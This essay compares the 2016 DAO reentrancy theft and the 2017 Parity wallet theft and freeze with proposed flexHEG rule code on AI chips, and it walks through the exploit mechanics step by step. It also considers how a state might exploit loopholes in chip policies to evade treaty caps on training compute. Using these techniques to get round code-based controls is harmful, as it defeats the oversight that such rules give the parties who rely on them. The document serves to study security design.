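# Smart-contract exploits as evidence about expressive rule code on AI chips

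## Smart contracts and the AI chip rules compared with them

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. Nick Szabo coined the term and wrote an introduction to the idea in 1994, according to the beginner's guide from Ethereum, a blockchain built around such programs (*Introduction to smart contracts*). Since 2016, attackers have repeatedly taken money out of contracts by using the code in ways its programmers did not foresee, and some contracts have locked up their users' money without any theft. More recently, researchers have proposed placing rules written as code beside the chips that train AI systems, so that states could hold one another to a treaty. Attackers have had strong reasons to break smart contracts for ten years, so the contracts' record is worth studying before anyone writes the chip rules.

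### Blockchains, transactions and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger, or record of who owns what. Many computers, called nodes, keep matching copies of it without a central bookkeeper. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), which set out Ethereum's design before its launch, describes such a ledger as a state, which is the list of balances, and a function that changes it. A transaction is a signed request to change the list. The function takes the old state and the transaction and returns either a new state or an error. If Alice and Bob hold $50 each, a request to send $20 from Alice to Bob leaves Alice with $30 and Bob with $70. A request to send $70 returns an error because Alice has only $50.

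Nodes group transactions into blocks. Each block contains a fingerprint of the previous block, a short number that changes if anyone alters that block's contents, so rewriting an old entry breaks every later link. The nodes also follow a common procedure for choosing the next block, which settles the order of transactions.

Ethereum has two types of account. A person controls an ordinary account with a private key, a secret number that produces signatures. A contract account has no private key, and only its code controls it. When a transaction reaches the contract's address, the code runs and can read and write the contract's storage, pay out the contract's money and send messages to other contracts.

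Szabo compared smart contracts to a vending machine, and Ethereum's guide for developers, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, includes a contract that sells cupcakes. When deployed, it records its creator as the owner and starts with a stock of 100. The refill function first checks that the caller is the owner. The purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, then moves them to the buyer's balance. The contract works as a teaching example, but it has no function for withdrawing the ether. Anyone who deployed it as printed would collect payments that nobody, including the owner, could spend.

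The owner of an ordinary web server would add the missing function the next morning, but code on Ethereum stays as it is by default. The beginner's guide describes it as code that "cannot be changed once created", and the developers' guide adds that contracts cannot be deleted by default and that interactions with them are irreversible. The reason is that depositors who hand money to a program want to know that its author will not rewrite it afterwards. Developers who want to be able to fix their code can build an upgradeable contract, which keeps its address while authorised parties replace the code behind it, but then depositors have to trust those parties. Ethereum's page on *Smart contract security* notes that developers usually cannot patch a flaw in deployed code, and that stolen assets are very hard to track and mostly unrecoverable.

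The code is public because the nodes have to run it. Executing a contract is part of checking a block, so every node that checks the block repeats the execution. NIST, the US standards agency, requires in its *Smart contract* glossary entry that all of them reach the same result. Anyone with an account can call a contract by sending it a transaction, and the network does not screen callers. If a function is meant only for the owner, the code has to check who is calling, and if the programmer forgets that check, anyone can use the function.

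Contracts call each other by sending messages, which work like transactions except that contracts produce them. A message runs the recipient contract's code even if it only sends ether, so a simple payment can hand control to a program that a stranger wrote. Each computational step has a fee, measured in units of gas, and a transaction's gas budget covers the whole chain of calls. In the whitepaper's example, a transaction gives contract B 1,000 units. B uses 600 and then calls C, which uses 300, leaving B with 100 to finish. If C runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes C's changes, but B can continue.

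The *Ethereum Whitepaper* concludes that it is "safe" for one contract to call another, since the caller loses at most the gas it passed along. This is true of gas, but it doesn't cover what else the called program may do while it has control, such as calling back into the first contract before that contract has finished updating its records.

### Expressive code, trusted computing bases and invariants

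Rules are expressive when they are written in a language that can describe almost any computation, rather than chosen from a fixed list of settings. For example, if a thermostat accepts programs instead of just having a dial, its rules are expressive, and its owner can make it do things the manufacturer never considered.

Bitcoin and Ethereum sit at different points on this scale. Bitcoin lets users attach small scripts to their coins, for instance to require signatures from two out of three named keys, but the scripting language has no loops. Ethereum's language is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a general-purpose computer can carry out, within limits of time and memory. Ethereum's whitepaper also lists two other gaps in Bitcoin's scripts, which can't store state or control how much of a coin they release, and says that together these make withdrawal limits impossible.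 A rule such as "no more than $100 a day" is simple to program but needs a record of what has already been withdrawn. So a language can be "less expressive" in several ways, and a useful rule may need some of the missing features but not others. Generality also limits what any automatic check can establish about a program in advance.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a rule to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines it as all of a system's protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For the rule that only the owner can refill the cupcake machine, it includes the contract, the compiler that translated the contract into the low-level code that nodes run, the software on the nodes, and the device on which the owner keeps the private key. Even a twenty-line contract can therefore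 depend on a lot of work by other people. The web page that shows customers the remaining stock is outside the trusted computing base, because the rule still holds if that page breaks and shows a wrong number.

An invariant is a statement that should stay true whatever anyone does. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, connects invariants with safety properties, which express the idea that "nothing bad ever happens". In the whitepaper's sample code for a currency, an obvious invariant is that the total of all balances never changes. To send an amount, the code checks that the sender's balance is at least that amount, then subtracts it from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's, so the total stays the same.

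Now suppose the language allows negative amounts. A caller with an empty account asks to send minus 20 to Bob. The check passes, because zero is more than minus 20. Subtracting minus 20 gives the caller 20, and adding minus 20 to Bob's balance takes 20 away from him. The total is unchanged, so the invariant holds even though Bob has lost money. To prevent this, somebody has to think of a further invariant, that no balance falls without its owner's approval.

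Although the program ran exactly as written, the caller's trick is an exploit. An exploit is a use of code that its programmers did not intend and that gives the user something the rules should have denied.

### The flexHEG proposal

The chip rules considered here come from a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, sketched it. A three-part report commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA followed in April 2025.

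The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a separate, auditable "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign statements about what the chip has done, such as that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. It can also optionally block work that breaks a rule. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

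The chip policy is the set of rules that the guarantee processor applies. The chip's owner, a group of states acting together, or somebody in between could set these rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where rivals may have no inspector they all trust.

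Several of the proposed rules would suit a treaty. The simplest to state is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay connected with the same project, describes thresholds above which training would be banned or require a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that work only if they can verify that they are near trusted landmarks, which would make smuggled chips useless. Dalrymple has suggested something close to a cryptocurrency: a world supply of perhaps 50,000 tradable tokens, each a permit to run one advanced AI agent, like taxi medallions.

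The cap is a single number, but to check it the processors have to trace which computations, across thousands of chips, contributed to which model. This is one reason the designers did not settle for a list of settings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out 25 design goals. The first is that the system can execute general-purpose logic, so that it can support many kinds of guarantee. The tenth is a secure update process, in which the device accepts a change to its rules if, and only if, enough stakeholders named in advance have authorised it. An update may also change the conditions for accepting later updates.

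Dalrymple (2025) drew the connection with blockchains himself in *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk. He asked that the policy be "updatable by a smart contract like cryptographic mechanism", perhaps as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. He added that a quorum should be able to change the quorum, and that updates should be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly. The 2024 memo had already suggested renewing the firmware "using multisignature contracts". Multisig, or k-of-n approval, means that an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. On Ethereum, three of five and four of seven are common choices. Dalrymple was describing how the policy changes, and his remark doesn't require the chips to run on a blockchain.

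The proposal's supporters differ in emphasis on how reliable this code could be. Dalrymple told the same audience that HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, had shown between 2013 and 2017 that people can build software free of exploitable bugs. He expects AI to make the method, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), much cheaper. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, are more cautious about the first generations of the hardware. They find it implausible that anyone could justify trusting the mechanism as essentially flawless before it has been widely used. They also doubt that early versions could restrict future updates, partly because the rule language would have to be general enough to be flexible and simple enough for people to work out what would count as a backdoor.

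If the optimistic view is right, the losses from smart contracts mostly show the risk of skipping the proof. The currency example gives some reason for doubt, because a proof that the total never changes would have succeeded easily, yet the balance could still have been stolen.

### Why compare them, and on what evidence

People who write chip policies face much the same problem as people who write smart contracts. A contract uses code to guard money, and a chip policy uses it to guard the capacity to train a powerful model. Both have to be written on the assumption that some users are hostile, since anyone can call a contract, and a flexHEG chip may belong to a government that signed the treaty but wants to get around it. Attackers can also study both sets of rules for as long as they like. FlexHEG's designers want the system to be open source so that every party can audit it, which would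 let attackers read it too.

Flaws are also hard to fix in both systems, for different reasons. Smart contracts are hard to change by default. Chip policies are designed to be changeable, but under a treaty each change needs signatures from states that may distrust one another, and the flaw stays usable until they sign. A patch also doesn't undo a training run that used the loophole, just as fixing a contract doesn't return stolen ether.

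The record of smart-contract exploits is unusually rich, and probably richer than any record that chip policies would produce. A theft from a contract leaves a trail on a public ledger, and the owner often complains. Someone who evades a compute cap inside a sealed data centre has every reason to keep quiet, and there may be no victim to report it.

That record comes in several forms, and they do not all support the same conclusions. A case report can establish how one failure happened, often transaction by transaction, and whether the cause was a flaw in the contract, a flaw in the compiler or a stolen key. It cannot give a failure rate, and the best-known cases became famous because they were large. Incident surveys come closer to a rate because they count failures and losses and sort them by cause. But their results depend on which incidents became public and how the researchers defined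 their categories, and a count of thefts is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many contracts were exposed.

Neither form can settle whether expressiveness is to blame. A better test would compare languages that allow more with languages that allow less, while holding constant the money at stake and the skill of the programmers. Real comparisons rarely do this. A restrictive language may look safe only because contracts written in it hold little money and nobody has tried to attack them.

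Observing live systems is the best way to study repair. It can show how often people change contract code, who can change it, and whether the changes introduce new faults. But teams choose whether to make their contracts upgradeable, so a difference in outcomes between upgradeable and non-upgradeable contracts may reflect the teams more than the upgradeability. Experiments with AI agents offer more control, since researchers can give different attackers the same contract and measure what each one finds and at what cost. Their results depend on the choice of contracts, and an agent that reports a well-known bug may have read about it in training.

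## Case report: the theft from The DAO in 2016

On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a smart contract on Ethereum. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth more than $50 million at the time. The attacker used reentrancy, which means calling a program again before the first call has finished updating the program's records. The attack relied on calls between contracts, which Ethereum's whitepaper had described as safe.

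### A fund without managers

DAO stands for "decentralized autonomous organization". Investors sent ether to the contract and received tokens, which let them vote on proposals for spending the pool. A few people, called curators, had to put each proposal on an approved list before the fund could pay for it. The company Slock.it wrote the underlying code. By late May 2016 the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth $150 million, according to *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016), which called it the largest crowdfunding event in history. The total supply was then about 81 million ether, according to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* (2016), so the contract held about one seventh of all ether.

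Investors who wanted to leave The DAO, for instance because they disliked a proposal that was about to pass, had to use the split function instead of withdrawing their money directly. For each departing investor, it created a "child DAO" with the same code and moved their share of the ether into it. That investor was the child DAO's curator and normally its only investor. The ether had to stay there for 27 days. Turning it back into spendable money took another 34 days, as Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell, explained in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, on the blog Hacking, Distributed.

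### How the attack worked

Phil Daian, a doctoral student at Cornell, reconstructed the theft from the contract's code and the public ledger. As Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, showed, the split function worked in this order:

1. It looked up the caller's token balance and calculated the caller's share of the ether.
2. It moved that ether into the child DAO.
3. It paid the caller any rewards due, meaning a share of the profits from the fund's investments.
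4. It set the caller's token balance to zero.

The attacker exploited the third step, the reward payment. The account that called the split function was itself a contract, so the payment ran that contract's code, which called the split function again. The fourth step had not happened yet, so the balance was still intact. The function therefore moved the same share of ether a second time and paid the reward again, which set off a third call. The size of the reward hardly mattered, because even a payment of zero would have run the attacker's code. The fund had made no profits, and the ledger shows thousands of payments of 0.00000002 ether, one for each nested call.

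The attacker could nest only about thirty calls. The unfinished calls would then complete one by one, each setting the attacker's balance to zero, which would leave the attacker with about thirty times the proper share but no tokens to try again with. So before the calls completed, the attacker's code used the ordinary transfer function to move the tokens to a second account. The split function then zeroed an account that was already empty, and the attacker sent the tokens back and repeated the process.

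Suppose the pool holds 1,000 coins and the attacker is entitled to 10 of them. The first call moves 10 coins and runs the attacker's code before lowering the attacker's balance. The balance is still 10 when the second call runs, so that call moves 10 more. Thirty nested calls take 300 coins and leave 700. The theft would end there without the transfer trick, which lets the attacker repeat the round. Three rounds take 900 coins, and ten calls in a fourth take the last 100. The payout stays at 10 throughout because the real function calculated each share from totals recorded once, at the first split, rather than from the coins remaining.

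The programmer can prevent this attack by updating the balance before making the payment. The function records the 10 coins owed, sets the balance to zero and then pays. When the attacker's code calls again, the balance is already zero, so the second call transfers nothing and thirty nested calls pay out only 10 coins in total. Christian Reitwiessner, who worked on Ethereum's main contract language, Solidity, had published this correction a week before the theft in a blog post titled *Smart contract security*. His version also restores the balance if the payment fails.

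Reitwiessner also pointed out that The DAO's reward code sent ether with a more general command than Solidity's standard one, and that this command passed on all the available gas. The standard command blocks this kind of attack because it gives the recipient too little gas to make another payment. It would have been enough for paying a reward.

### The invariant that failed

The contract should always have held at least as much ether as it owed its members. In the example, it owes 1,000 coins and holds 1,000. Right after the first payment it holds 990, but its records still show debts of 1,000 because it hasn't lowered the attacker's balance yet. Even an honest withdrawal briefly breaks this invariant, until the next few instructions restore it. The attacker's code ran during that interval. By the end of the first round in the example, the contract holds 700 coins and owes the other members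 990.

A contract can check the invariant in its own code and still be open to attack. Hacking, Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) discusses a vulnerable 31-line contract by Peter Borah in which each function checks that the contract's ether is not below the total that members have deposited. Roughly, the attacker starts a withdrawal and, while it is pending, deposits the same ether again and transfers the credit to a second account. The contract then holds more ether than its own tally shows. The check detects only a shortage, so it passes, and the attacker can drain the excess.

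An earlier version of the check required the two totals to match exactly, which would have prevented the theft. But anyone could have disabled that version by sending the contract a tiny stray payment, after which the totals would never match again. The programmer loosened the check to avoid this problem, which made the theft possible.

The post recommends a lock on every function, so that the contract rejects new calls while an earlier one is in progress. (Years later, a compiler bug broke such locks in some contracts.) The post also proposes that Ethereum itself forbid callbacks unless a contract explicitly allows them, on the grounds that very few contracts need them. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, thought an outright ban would probably have unexpected effects of its own (Buterin, 2016, *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*). He gave the example of an exchange that lets people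 trade any asset, which has to call contracts that its programmers have never seen.

### Warnings and an undeployed fix

The bug was known before the theft. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, says his colleague Andrew Miller gave the first warning about reentrancy in August 2014. An audit of Ethereum's virtual machine, the program that runs contract code on each node, had also identified the problem.

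The most prominent warning about The DAO concerned voters' incentives, not the flaw used in the theft. In late May 2016, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Sirer called on the curators to stop approving proposals, and set out seven concerns in Hacking, Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). For example, someone who voted against a proposal could not leave until the vote closed, so sceptics did better to leave at once or abstain, and bad proposals would look popular. In a "stalking attack", a hostile investor could follow a leaver into the child DAO, hold more than half of its money and block the leaver's withdrawal.

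One of their two suggested remedies was to let investors withdraw ether instantly, which was a sensible answer to stalking. But if The DAO had adopted it without also finding the reentrancy bug, the attacker could probably have withdrawn the money the same day.

Specific warnings followed in June. Peter Vessenes, a blockchain entrepreneur, wrote a post about the recursive-call attack. A member of another project, Maker, read it and successfully tested the attack on Maker's own code. A user of The DAO's forum then confirmed that The DAO's reward code had the same flaw. Slock.it had a fix within about a day but could not install it. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported on 14 June that the decision now lay with the fund's 23,000 voting members. Stephen Tual, Slock.it's founder, had assured members on 12 June that no funds were at risk,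 since the fund had no rewards to pay out.

The attacker must already have filed a split proposal, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", by about 10 June, because such proposals had to stay open for a week before anyone could execute them.

Faster voting wouldn't have saved the fund either, because the fix did not work. It correctly made the reward function update its own records before paying. But the split function still called the reward function before zeroing the caller's balance, and the reward function still sent a payment when the amount due was zero, so the attacker could have re-entered through that empty payment. Daian thought so many reviewers had missed the bug because they read one function at a time and assumed that a call to a safe function is safe. According to Sirer, Slock.it had even had the designer of Solidity review the code. A proof that the reward function never overpays would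 not have ruled out the attack either, because it would not have covered how the split function used the reward function.

### The holding period and the soft fork

The stolen ether was locked in a child DAO for 27 days, as it would have been for anyone leaving the fund. The developers had made it hard to leave, and nobody seems to have planned the delay as a defence against theft, but it limited the damage more than any check in the code did. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that the attacker would be unable to withdraw the ether for nearly four weeks. He also advised programmers to keep less than about $10 million in any one contract until they had better tools.

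The delay also harmed honest investors. A child DAO ran the same code as its parent and so had the same bug, which left those who fled stuck for weeks in a contract that the attacker could drain too. The attacker had voted for other people's pending splits, apparently to be able to follow them into their child DAOs. A group of friendly hackers used the same exploit to move the remaining ether, then worth around $100 million, to a "Whitehat DAO" for protection. Holding the stolen coins in place did not remove every reward for the theft, because the price of ether fell by more than 40% over the following weekend and anyone who knew of the attack in advance could have profited by betting against the currency. Daian found no proof that the attacker did.

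Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, which tightens the network's rules once most miners adopt it. Miners were the operators whose computers then assembled Ethereum's blocks. Under the new rule, they would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, announced software that let miners vote on this freeze through a setting in the blocks they produced, with a decision due around 30 June. The freeze would also have blocked withdrawals by people who had split off legitimately, and he proposed to exempt them in a later patch.

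Two days before the deadline, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer showed on Hacking, Distributed (2016) that the patch would let anyone cripple the network for free. Gas fees normally prevent this, because the sender of a failed transaction still pays for the computation it used. But a transaction that broke the new rule would be invalid, so its sender would pay nothing. An attacker could send programs that performed a million heavy calculations and called The DAO only in the last line. Miners would run all the calculations before finding the forbidden call and discarding the transaction.

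Miners couldn't reliably filter out such programs before running them. A program can disguise the address it will call, or call it only after a certain block. Because Ethereum's language is general-purpose, no method can predict what every program will do without running it. Even a rule as simple as "nobody moves this money" therefore took a lot of computation to enforce on programs written in an expressive language.

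The same day, Lange (2016) advised miners in *Security Alert* to vote against the freeze. He said there was no hurry because no money could leave the affected contracts before 14 July. Miners changed their votes within hours (Hacking, Distributed, *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship*, 2016), and the soft fork never took effect. The developers had written the emergency patch in about a week, and outsiders found its flaw just in time. If the holding period had been three days, the only options would have been a dangerous patch or no patch.

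### The hard fork and the two chains

That left a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that all participants must adopt to stay on the same chain. Wilcke (2016) published the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a new contract, which would pay investors one ether for every 100 tokens. An online poll of ether holders would decide whether the most common Ethereum software adopted the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% support in the poll.

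The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The new software left all past transactions in place and made a single change to the balances that no transaction could have made under the old rules. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether, including the ether that the friendly hackers had rescued, and that roughly 85% of miners had followed the fork. Investors had already collected 4.5 million ether. Nearly ten years later, DL News reported that about 75,000 unclaimed ether, by then worth over $220 million, would go into a fund for Ethereum's security.

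The users who rejected the fork kept running the old software. On their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, the theft was not reversed. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains, and since the chains accepted the same signed transactions, anyone could copy a payment from one to the other. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, advised users of the old chain to move their coins to a new account to prevent this. Sirer wrote that by 2026 Ethereum Classic had far less than 1% of Ethereum's value.

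The network could repair the damage because an overwhelming majority agreed on who had lost what and because the money had not moved. The decision to repair it was still bitter, and the later vote on restoring funds frozen in Parity wallets showed that it had not settled what Ethereum would do next time.

### Did the attacker break the rules?

The day after the theft, an open letter appeared from someone claiming to be the attacker. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. They called any fork a seizure of legitimate property and threatened to sue. The letter may have been a hoax. According to CryptoCoinsNews, Buterin said its digital signature looked wrong and that he would not trust the letter without a proper one.

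The argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, though, because it rests on The DAO's own terms. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, quoted terms from the fund's website under which no other document could add obligations or guarantees to those in the code. A user called substance investor (2016), in *Ethereum*, copied the full letter to a mailing list. The letter also cites a clause under which the code controlled if a description conflicted with it. Investors had agreed to these terms when they bought in. If the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had not broken it.

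Sirer partly accepted this. He wasn't sure the theft counted as a hack, because calling something a bug requires a specification of what the program should do, and The DAO had none. He also noted that the principle seemed to apply in only one direction. If the attacker had lost money through a mistake, he wrote, the developers would have kept it and told the attacker that this was how programmed money works.

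Buterin took the opposite view, that every theft from a smart contract is a gap between what the code does and what people intended it to do. If the two were the same by definition, any theft would count as a donation. He did not think better languages or proofs could close the gap completely, because people can't fully express what they intend. No theorem can establish "fairness", and a list of fairness conditions long enough to cover every case might itself contain a bug. His position explains why most people saw a theft, but it gives no procedure for deciding cases where intentions are disputed.

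The dispute then moved from the contract to the protocol, where supporters of the forks could also say that they were following the rules as written. Szilágyi argued that the soft fork broke no rule of the protocol, because miners had always been free to leave transactions out. The founders of Ethereum Classic replied with a declaration that "code is law". They accepted changes that repaired or improved the technology, but not changes that altered the ledger to correct an outcome. They asked who could judge right and wrong for a worldwide community with no common law. They also called the poll of ether holders unrepresentative and complained that the developers had first described it as unofficial. Their objection to the process had merit, because the developers settled the rules of the vote after they knew who would gain from it.

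Courts are still hearing similar arguments. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a US judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud and money laundering, a year after a jury failed to reach a verdict. In 2023 the brothers had run a validator, a computer that helps to produce Ethereum's blocks, and used it to take $25 million from automated trading programs. Their victims were rival traders, whereas The DAO's were investors in a common fund. An acquittal on criminal charges also does not decide who should keep the money.

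A government that exceeded a cap on training compute through a loophole in the chip policy could write much the same letter, saying that it had signed the code, that the guarantee processors had approved every step, and that other states were inventing a rule after the fact. Those states would have a stronger reply if the treaty stated the purpose of the cap in ordinary language and gave that text priority over the code. The DAO's terms gave priority to the code. But the parties would then need someone to decide what the text meant, and rival states may not trust anyone to do that.

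## Case report: the Parity wallet theft and freeze of 2017

On 19 July 2017 a thief took 153,037 ether, then worth about $30 million, from three multisig wallets built with software from Parity Technologies. Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood had started the company. Parity replaced the faulty code the next day. On 6 November a user destroyed the replacement code, apparently by accident, and the owners of 587 wallets lost access to 513,774 ether, which they still cannot reach.

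### Many wallets, one library

Companies liked multisig wallets because no single employee could empty them.

Publishing a contract on Ethereum costs gas, and a longer contract costs more. As Haseeb Qureshi explained, programmers therefore save money directly when they avoid repeating code. All Parity's multisig wallets needed the same logic, so Parity published most of it once, in a library contract. Each user then got a much smaller contract that passed its calls on to the library.

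The small contracts used a command called delegatecall, which runs another contract's code on the caller's storage. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) compares this to pasting the library's code into the wallet. Suppose Ann's wallet needs two signatures and Ben's needs one. Both wallets run the same withdrawal code, but the code reads each wallet's own settings. If somebody called the library directly, the code would read the library's own storage, where Parity had stored no settings.

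### The July theft

The library's set-up function, initWallet, recorded a wallet's owners, the number of signatures it needed and its daily spending limit. Each wallet ran this function once, when a user created the wallet. The function did not check who was calling it or whether the wallet already had owners.

An outsider could overwrite the wallet's list of owners by sending the wallet a call to initWallet. The wallet contract had no function with that name, but it had a catch-all rule that forwarded any call it didn't recognise to the library, whose code would then overwrite the list. A programmer who read only the wallet contract would have concluded that outsiders couldn't reach initWallet, because the function wasn't there.

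The thief needed two transactions per wallet, as Palladino (2017) showed on the day of the theft. The first made the thief the only owner and set the number of required signatures to one. The second withdrew the money. The victims were three projects that had raised funds by selling tokens: Edgeless Casino, Swarm City and æternity. The attack on Edgeless cost 60 cents in gas and took 26,793 ether, worth about $6.1 million.

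According to Hacking Distributed, ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw because initWallet did exactly what its programmers wanted. The mistake was that anyone could call it. Solidity made functions public unless the programmer chose otherwise. Some of the library's functions were explicitly labelled "external", so a reader could easily assume that the unlabelled ones were private. The post recommended making functions private by default, but it described complexity as the more fundamental problem. The developers would probably have noticed the missing restriction in a single contract, and it would have done no harm without the catch-all rule. The flaw had been in Parity's public code since December 2016.

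A group of volunteers found the other vulnerable wallets and emptied them with the same exploit before the thief could. They saved more than 377,000 ether, worth about $72 million, and other tokens worth $78 million, in total roughly five times what the thief took. They promised to return everything in corrected wallets.

They could not recover the stolen ether because a Parity wallet, unlike The DAO, paid out at once. The thief seems to have been slow to spend it. *Parity Multisig Wallet Hack Resulting in a $34 Million Loss* (2017), an entry in an incident database, traced 125,995 ether that the thief still controlled in July 2023.

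### The replacement library

Parity's new library went live at 16:39 UTC on 20 July. Its set-up function first checked whether the wallet already had owners and stopped if it did. This check protected every wallet that used the library.

The new check did not protect the library. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes standard contract code, pointed out after the freeze that a library is a contract with its own storage. Parity never ran the set-up function on the library itself, so the library's count of owners was zero. Anyone who called the function directly would pass the check and become the library's owner.

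An owner could also destroy the contract. Parity's wallets had a "kill" function, based on Ethereum's self-destruct command, so that people could retire wallets they no longer needed. The library still had this function because Parity had tried to be careful. In a post-mortem quoted by the security company Sophos, Parity said it had started from an audited wallet and changed as little as possible to turn it into a library. But the auditors had examined a wallet that would have owners, not an ownerless library that hundreds of other wallets would depend on. *Parity Wallet Hack 2* (mattcondon, 2017) reports that nobody audited the July patch.

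Solidity already offered a safer type of contract for libraries. It cannot store changeable data, so it cannot have an owner. Parity had used an ordinary contract instead.

The same code would have been safe if Parity had sent one more transaction to initialise the library. Even a reviewer who understood the source code perfectly would have had to check the library's current state on the ledger to know whether anyone had sent it.

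In August a contributor called 3esmit pointed out on GitHub, where Parity published its code, that the set-up function would be open in the library. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* quoted the message, in which 3esmit recommended calling the function "just to ensure no one will use it". In the quoted passage, 3esmit doesn't mention the kill function or say what an outsider could do with it.

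Parity interpreted the advice as a "convenience enhancement", according to the company's account in Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack*. It changed its source code so that future libraries would initialise themselves, and planned to release the change in a regular update. That update had not gone out by November. Even then, it would have created a new library at a new address, and existing wallets would have kept using the old one. To protect those wallets, someone had to call the library already running. Anyone could have done this, including 3esmit, and mattcondon notes that a caller could have locked the library permanently by giving it an empty owner.

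### The destruction on 6 November

The library had been running for about 109 days when a user called devops199 found it. mattcondon reconstructed the afternoon from the ledger and from public messages, with times in UTC:

1. At 14:33, devops199 called the library's set-up function and became its only owner.
2. At 15:25, devops199 called the kill function, which deleted the library's code.
3. At 15:54, devops199 reported the problem on GitHub.
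4. At 19:51, Parity issued a warning to users.

The first step was close to what 3esmit had recommended. If devops199 had stopped there, the wallets would have kept working, but a stranger would have been able to disable them.

The report, devops199 (2017), *anyone can kill your contract*, contained the sentence "I accidentally killed it". It also described how a query about whether an address owned one of the wallets now returned "true" for any address. The wallets were still forwarding their calls to an address with no code, and Ethereum treats such a call as successful even though it does nothing. Strangers still couldn't take the money, because withdrawals did nothing either. The wallets could still receive ether, because the code that accepted deposits was in the wallets themselves, but they could never pay it out.

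Early estimates of the loss ran as high as $280 million, as Fortune (2017) reported. Parity later put it at 513,774.16 ether, worth somewhat over $150 million at the time. A group of victims broke the total down in the *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*, a recovery plan from November 2025. Polkadot, a blockchain project that Parity was building, lost access to 306,276 ether, and the investment platform ICONOMI to 114,939. Together they account for 82% of the total. (The group counts 598 wallets, against Parity's 587.)

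Buterin's advice to keep less than about $10 million in any one contract would have limited the July theft, but not the freeze. The average frozen wallet held about 875 ether, roughly $260,000, and the library contract didn't need to hold any. The wallets belonged to hundreds of unconnected people, but one transaction disabled them all because they relied on the same library.

Nobody took any of the ether. The kill function pays out whatever the destroyed contract holds, but the users' money was in their own wallets. A bet against the currency would have earned little, because the price of ether fell by almost 3% that day and soon recovered, according to BloombergQuint's *Security or Not, Ethereum's Soul Searching Isn't Over*. One collector, locked out of about $1 million, nevertheless called the destruction "deliberate and fraudulent" in The Register's *Parity's $280m Ethereum wallet freeze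 was no accident* (2017). The ledger records what devops199 did, but nobody can establish the motive from it.

The flaw may have lasted so long partly because exploiting it offered no profit. A thief who found the ownerless library would have seen nothing to steal. Developers who rank flaws by what a thief could earn would also give this one a low priority, even though it would be among the most useful to someone who wanted to do damage.

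The freeze violated what computer scientists call a liveness property, a requirement that something must eventually happen. In this case, owners who approve a withdrawal must eventually get their money. The most obvious invariant for a wallet, that no ether leaves without the owners' approval, still holds for all the frozen wallets. That invariant is a safety property, and a proof of a safety property would not have covered the liveness requirement.

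### Why nobody could repair the wallets

In July the volunteers rescued funds by using the same exploit as the thief. They could not do this in November because there was no code left to exploit.

Publishing another copy of the library would not have repaired the wallets, because Parity had written the original library's address into each wallet as a constant, with no function for changing it. OpenZeppelin argued that an upgrade mechanism could have switched all the wallets to a safe library, though whoever controlled it could just as easily have switched them to one that stole the money.

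The other possibility was to put a new library at the old address. Ethereum's rules did not forbid this, but nobody can choose a contract's address directly. Ethereum calculates it by hashing the details of the contract's creation into a 160-bit number. Finding details that produced the old address would mean searching about 10^48 possibilities, which no computer could do.

The victims were unlikely to get compensation from Parity either. The law firm Proskauer noted that Parity gave the software away under a licence that disclaimed all liability, and that US courts usually uphold such terms. A negligence claim would have been difficult, and Parity might not have had enough money or insurance to pay if it lost.

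### EIP-999 and the vote

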